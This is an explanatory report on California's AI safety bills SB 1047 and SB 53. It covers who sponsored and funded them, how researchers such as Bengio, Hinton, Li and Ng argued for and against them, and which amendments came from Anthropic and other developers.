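Encode and Economic Security California Action returned as sponsors of SB 53, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not. The third sponsor was Secure AI Project, a newer group that Nick Beckstead and Thomas Woodside helped found. Encode (2025) listed the three sponsors in a July release without explaining the change, and Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) gave no reason either. In the statement on the veto, Calvin had promised on the Action Fund's behalf to keep "advocating fiercely for AI safety in California."

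Part of the explanation may be that its main negotiator left. Encode's staff biography credits Nathan Calvin with leading the Action Fund's work with Wiener on SB 1047. By July 2025 he was promoting SB 53 as Encode's general counsel and vice president of state affairs. The Action Fund may also have shifted its focus to Washington, though this is only a guess based on its statement that its executive director, Varun Krovi, is a former Capitol Hill chief of staff. Calvin's move shows that the list of sponsors changed more than the people working on the bills did.

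The sponsors of SB 53 also worked with the governor's office before the final vote, which the campaign for SB 1047 had apparently failed to do. Encode told CalMatters that the office helped shape the last amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). After the 2024 veto of SB 1047, Wiener complained that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

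### Who pays the sponsors

The Center for AI Safety has the best-documented funding. Friedman put its grants from Open Philanthropy at around $10 million. Open Philanthropy is a foundation close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. Another donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longterm Wiki, which reproduces a table from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists 2025 grants from Tallinn of $289,000 to the Center and $772,000 to its Action Fund. The Action Fund's grant equals about a third of its 2024 spending, but it came too late to pay for work on SB 1047, and the Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53.

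Encode has at least approached the same donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists Encode, along with the Center and the Action Fund, as a group that could use more money, though the listing is not a grant. Comparable figures for Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project are harder to find.

These donors also have ties to developers. Tallinn helped pay for a research fund of more than $10 million alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, a notice from the Frontier Model Forum, which those four companies founded as an industry body. In May 2021, Anthropic announced that Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. People who could profit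 from Anthropic's success have therefore helped fund a group that wrote rules for Anthropic and its competitors.

Hendrycks began advising xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023, and told TIME that he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest. In November 2024, he became a $12-a-year adviser to Scale AI, which labels training data for developers. The token pay removes most of the financial motive, but an adviser can still be loyal to a company or value access to it. Musk endorsed SB 1047, and Astral Codex Ten gave Hendrycks much of the credit. The bill would have applied to xAI as well.

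### The dispute over Gray Swan

The most specific charge against a sponsor concerned Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan, a company he co-founded that sells AI safety tools. It launched publicly in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly. Friedman's article argued that a law requiring safety tests and outside audits would create customers for Gray Swan, and that Hendrycks might profit from a market he had helped design. Hendrycks replied that the audits would check whether a company had done what it promised, much as an accounting firm does, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. The article countered that auditors would still need test data, which one of Gray Swan's products could supply.

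Eight days later, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict." The company added that it took no position on the bill and would not become an auditor. Astral Codex Ten valued the shares at about $20 million, without giving a source.

The critics had a fair point about the stake. Hendrycks was publicly promoting a bill that required safety testing while he owned part of a company that sold tools for such testing, and he gave up the shares only after the press noticed. The charge is much weaker as an explanation of what the bill contained. Wiener's 2023 outline already provided for audits. The March 2024 text called for them only "as appropriate," and the Assembly committee's amendments made outside audits compulsory. The sponsors may have encouraged that change, but no public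 document shows that they did.

### Did a few philanthropists buy the agenda?

*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported a broader accusation from White House AI adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who suggested that some safety groups served themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. OpenAI had also subpoenaed several nonprofits that criticized it.

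The timing is evidence against the idea that donations to the Action Fund put the bill on the agenda. Wiener published his outline in September 2023, when the fund was still spending very little. Its spending grew about seventeenfold in 2024, so donors paid for much of the later campaign. Donors could also have influenced the bill earlier and less directly, by funding the researchers and organizations whose ideas circulated at the San Francisco salons. Checking this would require grant records for the people Wiener met there, and he hasn't named them.

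The sponsors also did not act like agents of the developers. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but a year later the center's Action Fund sponsored a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Secure AI Project has kept asking for more than SB 53 requires. In its 2026 endorsement of Tom Steyer for governor, published by his campaign, it praised his commitment to minimum safety standards and to mandatory safety testing before a model goes on sale.

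The Center for AI Safety's independence from Anthropic is harder to judge. Some of the Center's donors had invested in Anthropic, but SB 1047 gave the company no exemption, and Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic did not get every amendment it wanted. But according to the sponsors' statement on the veto, Anthropic later said the bill was good on balance. Sponsoring SB 1047 is therefore only modest evidence that the Center would act against Anthropic's wishes.

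## What did Bengio, Hinton and other researchers do for and against the bills?

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton publicly supported SB 1047 from the day Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. In the announcement from Wiener's office, Hinton said the bill took "a very sensible approach" and called for "legislation with real teeth." Bengio described the bill as a major step toward requirements he had recommended to legislators. He may therefore have influenced the bill before its first draft, but he didn't say which legislators he had advised or what he had recommended.

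Bengio and Hinton made their fullest statement on August 7, while the bill was in the Assembly. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) urged Governor Newsom and the leaders of both chambers to support the bill. The other two signers were Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Eight days later, Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, answered an op-ed criticizing the bill by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. A note under his article disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange it. In early September, Bengio and Hinton signed a longer letter from academics, and on September 9 Hinton, who used to work at Google, signed a statement by AI company employees.

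In 2025, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Lessig and others also signed a letter endorsing SB 813, a California bill that wasn't Wiener's. They called it the "most responsive, well-designed model yet."

### The case for SB 1047

In their August 7 letter, the four professors argued that SB 1047 required little of AI companies. They wrote that it created no licenses, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them strictly liable for a catastrophe. The professors called the bill the "bare minimum" and wrote that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Their description was accurate but incomplete, because the bill at that point also barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required outside audits from 2028.

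The professors admitted that nobody knew the exact nature or timing of the danger. They still considered the risks "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing, and thought some could appear within years. When investors dismissed the risks as science fiction, the professors replied that companies should then have no objection to being accountable for them. That reply works only if compliance is cheap. A company whose models are harmless still has to pay for tests, audits and lawyers, and it may hold back a useful model because it can't predict what a court will consider reasonable.

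The professors also argued that companies break voluntary promises under competitive pressure. Bengio told TIME that he doubted companies would solve these problems "while locked in their race for market share and profit maximization." If one developer delays a model for testing and its rival doesn't, the first loses customers, whereas a law binds both. The letter cited Boeing as an example of what can happen when regulators let a company police itself.

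In his op-ed, Bengio wrote that society can't let corporations "grade their own homework," yet he praised the bill for relying on their self-assessments. These positions are consistent only if someone can punish a careless assessment, so his argument depended heavily on the attorney general's power to sue and on fines large enough to deter carelessness.

The letter also answered two economic objections. It argued that the bill would not affect most startups, because few could afford a model that cost $100 million to train, and that leaving California would not help a large company, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state.

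### Who else supported it

The sponsors counted more than 70 academic supporters. The published version of Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues' *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (2024) has 81 signers, 37 of them doctoral students. The professors included the Berkeley statistician Bin Yu and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting AI companies' claims. The signers said they disagreed about which risks were most concerning but all wanted Newsom to sign the bill.

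The employees' statement had 113 signers when it appeared, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, and the sponsors later counted more than 120. Signers included Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) also listed xAI's head of legal as a signer. The academic and employee totals overlap slightly because Hinton signed both letters.

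The most telling signatures came from 37 people then working for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. They were a small share of those companies' staff, but they had relevant experience and little to gain by contradicting their employers. In their statement, they called it "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. This weakens the complaint by the California Chamber of Commerce and others that parts of the bill were technically infeasible.

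### The researchers who opposed it

Li's op-ed appeared on August 6, the day before the four professors' letter. Li (2024) wrote in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse, damage open-source AI and "deal a death knell" to academic research. She also called its thresholds arbitrary and objected that it ignored bias and deepfakes. Li said she was not against regulating AI and offered to work with Wiener on a different bill.

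Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had led the AI research group Google Brain, was another early critic. According to KQED, more than a million people viewed his post on X about the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the bill, which put him at odds with Bengio and Hinton, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at seven University of California campuses signed a joint statement against the bill, as did junior researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California. They criticized the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" and argued that fewer open models would harm research, according to CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the California Chamber of Commerce.

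In September, three Berkeley professors led a letter asking for a veto. Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues' *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists 228 signatures, but at least four people appear twice, and only about ten signers listed a faculty position. Most of the signers were founders, investors, engineers or policy advocates, including partners at Andreessen Horowitz and a senior director at the Chamber of Progress. The letter is therefore better evidence of opposition among startups than among scientists.

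### Would the bill have harmed open-source AI?

Open-source developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Li warned that the bill's "kill switch" requirement would make people afraid to build on models that someone else might delete. By then, the requirement covered only copies that the developer controls, a limit that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had proposed seven weeks earlier. The committee's staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy." Bengio also pointed out the limit in his reply, as did Marcus in an open letter to Li.

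Liability was a more serious problem for open models. A company that publishes weights can't monitor their use or take them back, and other people can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data). The June version of the bill kept the original developer responsible unless someone fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model subject to the bill.

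The committee's staff wrote of this duty, "It is not clear that this is possible." Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), while OpenAI said that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, could begin to change a model's behavior. The developer would therefore have to guarantee the model's safety against modifications far larger than the smallest ones that could begin to change its behavior.

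Wiener later set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy think tank, he cited this threshold and the words "controlled by the developer" as answers to the open-source community's concerns. The changes addressed the complaint about deletion and set a clearer limit on companies' responsibility for other people's work, but the original developer was still responsible for modifications that cost less than the threshold.

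Supporters accepted that the bill might stop developers from openly releasing some powerful models. The academics wrote in their letter that developers might "think more carefully" before releasing a model, and that this "would not be a bad thing." Bengio, a longtime supporter of open source, pointed to an open model that its developer could no longer withdraw, even though people were using it to generate child sexual abuse material. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether openly releasing the most powerful models is worth the risk than about the bill's effects.

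Critics also warned that China would benefit. Berkeley's Ion Stoica predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. He told The Markup (*Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024) that three of the six best open models were already Chinese. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese developers took the lead in open models anyway, though the bill might have sped this up.

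### Should developers answer for other people's misuse?

Li argued that no developer can predict every use of a model. In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*, Ng criticized the term "hazardous capability," which he said could make developers liable for what others did with their models. The June amendments replaced this term with "critical harm," but the bill still covered harm that a model merely enabled.

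The academics replied that a developer would have to pay damages only if four conditions held:

- The model caused or materially enabled a critical harm, such as mass casualties.
- The model was above the bill's computing and cost thresholds.
- A search engine, a weaker model or public information could not have served the same purpose.
- The developer had failed to take reasonable care.

The academics added that existing negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care. If so, Li overstated the danger, since a careful developer would not owe damages just because it failed to foresee a crime. But Li was criticizing an earlier version of the bill, which asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk. That sounds closer to a guarantee. The academics wrote after the wording had changed to "reasonable care."

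Nobody knew how courts would interpret "reasonable care" for a technology this new. The academics thought the phrase would let safety standards improve as the science did. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued in a comment on the veto letter that it would do the opposite, because if courts judge a company against common practice, the safest legal strategy is to copy everyone else. A company that tries a new safety method would take on extra liability. This is a weakness of negligence rules, though companies also copy one another when there is no law.

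### Should the law regulate models or their uses?

Ng told KQED that the bill made "a fundamental mistake of trying to regulate AI technology rather than address harmful applications." Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor who signed the veto letter, also urged Newsom to regulate use cases. A general-purpose model can help with medical research and weapons research. These critics wanted the law to apply to particular uses of a model, such as screening patients.

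This approach works well for hospitals and banks, which regulators can inspect and fine, but much worse for terrorists. The academics asked what the "application" would be when someone with no regard for the law uses a model to cause a massacre. Punishment would come too late, so they wanted the developer to take precautions first.

In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, suggested stopping such an attacker another way, by controlling the physical tools needed to make a weapon. That could reduce the risk of a biological attack without restricting any model, but it would do little against cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

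Ng also argued that the bill would make AI less safe because researchers need open models to find problems, as did Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor who helped lead the veto letter. Outside researchers, including many of the academics who supported the bill, do rely on open models for much of their work. Those supporters replied that some research may carry more risk than benefit, as in other fields. Neither side estimated how much research the bill would have prevented.

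### Were the tests and thresholds ready?

Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said the bill relied on underdeveloped tests and standards. Supporters answered that developers had already agreed, at an international summit in Seoul, to set risk thresholds and check whether their models crossed them. They argued that science good enough for those promises was good enough for a law. But a company can revise its promise if a test turns out to be useless, while it could be sued over the same test if a law required it.

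The cost threshold was easier to attack. Li wrote that academic models fell below it at the time, but that a large public investment in university computing could push them above it. A university would have had to spend more than $100 million training one model to be covered, so the danger to academia was remote. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a letter from think tanks and advocacy groups, made a stronger objection. Because computing gets cheaper, a competitor could train an equally powerful model six months later for less than $100 million and escape the rules. SB 53 later dropped the cost test.

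### What the researchers stood to gain

Several academic opponents had business interests in AI. Li had founded a startup valued at $1 billion, and one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the bill. Stoica co-founded the AI company Databricks. LeCun signed the veto letter as a professor at New York University, without mentioning that he worked for Meta, one of the bill's main opponents.

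Supporters had a stake in the bill too. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who signed the academics' letter as physics professors, also run the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. Russell directs a center for AI safety research at Berkeley, and Bengio wrote that the bill would encourage such research. Mandatory testing would probably have brought money and jobs to their field.

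These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't show that anyone was insincere. LeCun's employer gained from open models, but so did university researchers with no company to protect. Business ties don't reliably predict a researcher's position. Eric Ries endorsed SB 1047 at its launch, while Jeremy Howard, who co-founded Answer.AI with him, appears among the critics in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

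### What did the endorsements do?

The June committee analysis argued that regulation was urgently needed, citing a 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. It named Russell as a signer of the first and Bengio and Hinton as signers of the second. Newsom also mentioned Hinton. While the bill was pending, he said that California should respond when AI's inventors ask for regulation, but warned against overreach.

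Opponents used Li's name in the same way. The Chamber of Commerce summarized her op-ed at length three days after it appeared. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill and that former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. Lovely, a journalist sympathetic to the bill, wrote in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the members' letter prominently cited Li's op-ed and that Pelosi called her "California's top AI academic." He noted that neither mentioned her startup.

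It is harder to show that Li changed anyone's mind. Lofgren and Eshoo attributed their position in large part to the expert staff of the House science committee, and Lofgren wrote to Wiener against the bill just one day after Li's op-ed. They also cited work by other academics, including congressional testimony by the linguist Emily Bender. All of that work predated SB 1047, so it could support their doubts about AI risk forecasts but not their opposition to the bill itself.

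No public document links a change in the text of SB 1047 to Bengio, Hinton, Li, Ng or LeCun. Committee staff quoted the Chamber of Commerce both when explaining why they had narrowed the shutdown rule and when removing a provision that asked developers to certify a model as safe before training it. Academics had made similar complaints about open source, and Wiener thanked the open-source and AI communities for criticism that led to amendments, but those communities included companies as well as academics.

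Bengio's op-ed also contains no evidence that he changed the bill's text. He wrote that he hoped for "additional key amendments" to address industry's concerns. The op-ed ran on August 15, the same day as Wiener's last major package of amendments. Because Wiener's office had helped arrange the op-ed, Bengio was probably preparing readers for changes that Wiener had already decided on.

There is stronger evidence that AI company employees changed the bill. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They argued that whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many AI risks are not yet illegal. The committee's analysis opened with a long quotation from the letter, and Wiener promised to expand the bill's protections. The new version let employees report a dangerous model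 to the state even if the company had broken no law.

The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told The Markup that she helped add these protections because insiders felt muzzled by nondisclosure agreements. The timing, the wording and her explanation are all consistent with the employees' letter having influenced the protections, though news reports about OpenAI's exit agreements appeared around the same time and probably helped. Bengio, Hinton and Russell had endorsed the letter, so they may deserve a little of the credit.

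Newsom vetoed the bill despite the endorsements. They also can't explain its early success, because the Senate passed it 32–1 in May, before most of the public letters. After the veto, Newsom chose Li to help lead the group of researchers that advised him on a new policy, which gave her a more direct role than any of the bill's academic supporters had.

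## Which changes to SB 1047 came from Anthropic and other developers?

Anthropic had more visible influence on the text of SB 1047 than any other developer. It sent the legislature a list of specific changes on July 23, 2024, and Senator Wiener announced his last major amendments on August 15. Anyone can compare the list with the bill before and after those amendments. Wiener accepted about a third of Anthropic's requests in full and nearly half in part, and refused the rest. Some of the changes also had other advocates or were already planned when Anthropic sent its list.

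### The bill in July 2024

The July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance," but not full or practical certainty, that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to specify tests, and the results that would count as safe, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

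The planned Frontier Model Division would receive the protocols, issue guidance and update the computing thresholds. Each year, a senior executive would have to certify to the division, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied. The bill also required incident reports within 72 hours, identity checks on cloud companies' customers and outside audits from 2028. Developers and cloud companies would have to publish uniform prices.

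The attorney general could seek a fine for any violation from 2026 on, even if it had hurt nobody. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the smallest covered model, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

### What Anthropic proposed instead

Anthropic (2024) addressed its letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the bill's last committee before the Assembly floor. The company marked the letter "support if amended." It did not support the bill as written but promised to support it if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic requested. If the legislature made only some of them, Anthropic said it "may or may not" support the result.

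Anthropic objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state sues a company for inadequate precautions before anyone has been hurt. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing its own safety policy, and the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. Anthropic also argued that a new agency that had never built frontier models could easily require the wrong practices and lock the industry into them.

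The company proposed a "deterrence" model with three parts:

- Developers of models costing more than $100 million would have to publish a protocol, but the state would not decide what went into it.
- Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a company that failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.
- If a catastrophe did occur and a flaw in the protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

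Anthropic defended the third part by contrasting AI with laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts don't blame the manufacturer, because it could not have prevented the attack. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers should have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. On this point it sided with the bill's supporters against Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and most of the industry.

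A serious weakness of the proposal was that liability after a catastrophe deters only companies that think a catastrophe is possible and could afford to pay for one. Anthropic presented it as an advantage that honest skeptics could ignore risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril." But the public would also be at risk, and the damages from a mass-casualty attack could exceed everything a developer owns.

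### Anthropic's requests and the final text

The table compares Anthropic's requests with the July 3 version and with the final text, which the California Legislature passed on August 28 and 29.

| Anthropic's request | July 3 text | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only the duty to publish and follow a protocol, honesty about it, and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines for any violation | Fines only after harm or at imminent risk; injunctions for any violation | Partly adopted |
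| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging "reasonable care" | A factor in proposed jury instructions | A factor in the act itself | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | No Division; another agency takes over three of its tasks, under a nine-member board | Partly adopted |
| Drop uniform pricing | Required | Removed | Adopted |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Required | Required | Refused |
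| Remove perjury | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Yearly signed statement | Adopted |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements about the protocol and failures to follow it | Covers any breach of the safety duties and any dangerous model | Same | Refused |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Contractors need their own reporting process | Contractors still may not silence or punish staff, but can rely on the developer's process | Partly adopted |
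| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Above 3 × 10^25 operations | Above 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | Partly adopted |
| Report incidents in 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused |
| Publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years | Copy to the Division | Redacted version published and sent to the attorney general; full copy kept while the model is available, plus five years | Adopted |
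| Ask for less exact test plans before training | Specific tests and results, in repeatable detail | Testing procedure before training; repeatable test records before release | Partly adopted |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model early | Could be read to forbid it | Exempts reasonable evaluation from the release rules | Adopted |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Courts may order deletion | Mentions neither | Partly adopted |
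| Exclude US military and intelligence operations | No exclusion | Exempts duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract | Partly adopted |
| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Includes "other grave harms" of similar severity | Same | Refused |

In total, five of Anthropic's requests were adopted, seven were partly adopted and four were refused. If a partly adopted request counts as half, Anthropic got 53 percent of what it asked for. This figure is rough, since it weights every request equally and someone else might divide them differently.

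Anthropic (2024) gave a similar estimate in a letter to Governor Newsom on August 21, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It called the new version "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. This was weaker than the support it had promised if all of its changes were adopted. Anthropic still objected to the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules, but thought it could accept them if the state applied the law sensibly.

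In his letter, Amodei also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, saying they had underrated the danger of burdensome or illogical rules "until very late in the process."

### What happened to the fines

The most important amendment concerned enforcement. The final text let the attorney general sue over any violation at any time and ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Fines required only that a violation injure one person, damage property, lead to a theft or pose an imminent threat to public safety. News reports described the amendment inaccurately. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, for example, reported that the attorney general could no longer sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

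The amendments effectively swapped the conditions for fines and injunctions. Under the July text, the attorney general could seek a fine without showing any harm, but a court could order a company to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The final text applied nearly the same condition to fines and dropped it for injunctions. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund explained in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts already grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the swap may have changed less than the wording suggests. Still, Anthropic complained in its August letter that the attorney general could use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm had occurred.

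In one respect, the final text was easier on developers than Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic had been willing to let the state enforce requirements for publication and honesty before any harm occurred. Under the final text, a company that published no protocol could face an injunction, but the state could not fine it a percentage of its computing costs unless harm or an imminent threat followed.

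### How much credit does Anthropic deserve?

The best evidence of Anthropic's influence is the fine-tuning threshold. The July text had no dollar figure, Anthropic proposed $10 million, and the final text used that amount. The rule on keeping protocols for five years also matches Anthropic's request. Wiener, the bill's author, acknowledged the company's role. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) quotes him as saying that the amendments did not include everything Anthropic wanted, but that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed its core concerns. The request, the matching change and Wiener's acknowledgment all came within about three weeks, which is unusually good evidence of influence.

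Crouse also lists the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" among the amendments. Anthropic had not directly asked for it, but its letter criticized the first phrase and used the second. Since "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law, Wiener's office could easily have chosen it without Anthropic's help.

Anthropic deserves less credit for some of the other matches than the table suggests. For example, the final text required courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar developers, which looks like a response to Anthropic's request about reasonable care. But the same three words were in the bill's provisions on jury instructions until July 3, when Wiener replaced them with a more general reference to the protocol's quality. Anthropic therefore did not introduce the idea, though it may have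 helped bring it back.

More than 130 startup founders had also attacked the perjury clause in a letter circulated by the startup incubator Y Combinator, The Markup reported. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the meaning of perjury among the things opponents had misrepresented. Wiener probably gave up little by removing the word because, as Calvin noted, existing law already covered false documents submitted to a public agency.

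Anthropic was not the only reason for removing the Frontier Model Division either. Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator in July that he was open to dropping it, and Calvin attributed the change to stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead." An appropriations committee, which examines what bills cost the state, may also have wanted to avoid creating a new office. Calvin credited both startups and larger companies with the removal of uniform pricing.

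### What came from committee staff and the open-source community

Wiener had promised some of the August changes before Anthropic wrote its letter. According to the June 18 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he would keep working with the committee on the bill's enforcement provisions, its whistleblower protections, the structure of the Board of Frontier Models, and a home for CalCompute within California's university system. All four changed in August. So although Anthropic probably influenced how the enforcement rules changed, they might well have changed without it.

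Pressure from startups and open-source developers had begun by early summer. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, described a backlash involving more than 140 startups, the AI Alliance (a group of companies and university labs) and Andreessen Horowitz. It linked an earlier set of Wiener's amendments to the backlash. In early August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that develop or host open-source AI, wrote to Wiener that the bill needed work to avoid harming the open-source community, and thanked his staff for being willing to talk.

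Several of the amendments announced a week later addressed open-source concerns. One clarified that a person who builds on an already fine-tuned model counts only the computing they use themselves. Another excluded harms that the original developer's model had not caused or materially enabled. The $10 million threshold also helped, because anyone who spent less on fine-tuning had no duties as a developer, and no state agency could lower the figure. Anthropic supplied that figure, though open-source groups probably gave Wiener a reason to set a threshold.

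These changes didn't satisfy the critics. After the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Newsom to consider the "serious harm" it might do to open source and to pursue alternatives. In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance." He thought they appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for universities. However, academics gained a second seat on the board, and the final text called for placing CalCompute in the University of California if possible.

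Some of the changes made the bill stricter. The final text moved the first outside audits from 2028 to 2026 and made the state's rules for auditors binding. It also allowed fines against auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. None of this was on Anthropic's list, and the company told Newsom it was worried about the audit rules. Perhaps Wiener or the sponsors wanted stronger audits in return for giving up the Division and most of the fines that could be imposed before harm occurred, but no public document confirms such a trade.

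### What OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for

In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent Wiener a five-page letter criticizing the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and for placing unrealistic duties on open-source providers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta gives away its Llama models, so it had more to lose than its rivals from being held responsible for modified copies. A week before the August amendments, another Meta official told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix." Meta declined to discuss the amendments.

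Google warned lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment," The Markup reported. This prediction was about the whole bill and included no proposed wording for Wiener to accept or refuse.

OpenAI declared its opposition to the bill on August 21, the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. OpenAI (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It said that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that federal agencies have the necessary experts, whom the states would compete to hire. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Anthropic, by contrast, told Newsom that federal action might be best in theory but that Congress would probably not act in time.

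Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticize any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He exaggerated slightly, because OpenAI had objected to giving the attorney general and a state board responsibility for such weapons risks. But its complaint was about which government should act, which no amendment to a state bill could have fixed. Two former OpenAI employees wrote to Newsom that the company was opposing "extremely light-touch requirements," most of which it claimed to follow voluntarily. OpenAI said they had mischaracterized its position.

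OpenAI's letter also came too late to influence the text. Wiener had announced his main amendments six days earlier, and LegiScan dates the last amended version August 22. But OpenAI thanked Wiener's staff for talking with it over several months, so it may have asked for changes in private.

### Did opposing the bill win any changes?

No public document links a particular change in the August text to Google, Meta or OpenAI, but all three would have benefited from the changes Anthropic won. Meta executives would have had the same relief from perjury liability as Anthropic executives, and Meta could have made more use of the open-source changes than Anthropic.

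A legislator has little reason to accept edits from a company that will oppose the bill anyway. Anthropic offered a possible endorsement in return, which would have undercut the claim that no developer could work under SB 1047. The other companies' opposition made that endorsement more valuable, so Google and Meta may have improved Anthropic's bargaining position without asking for any amendments. They also gave Wiener a reason to make the bill easier to vote for. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might help it pass.

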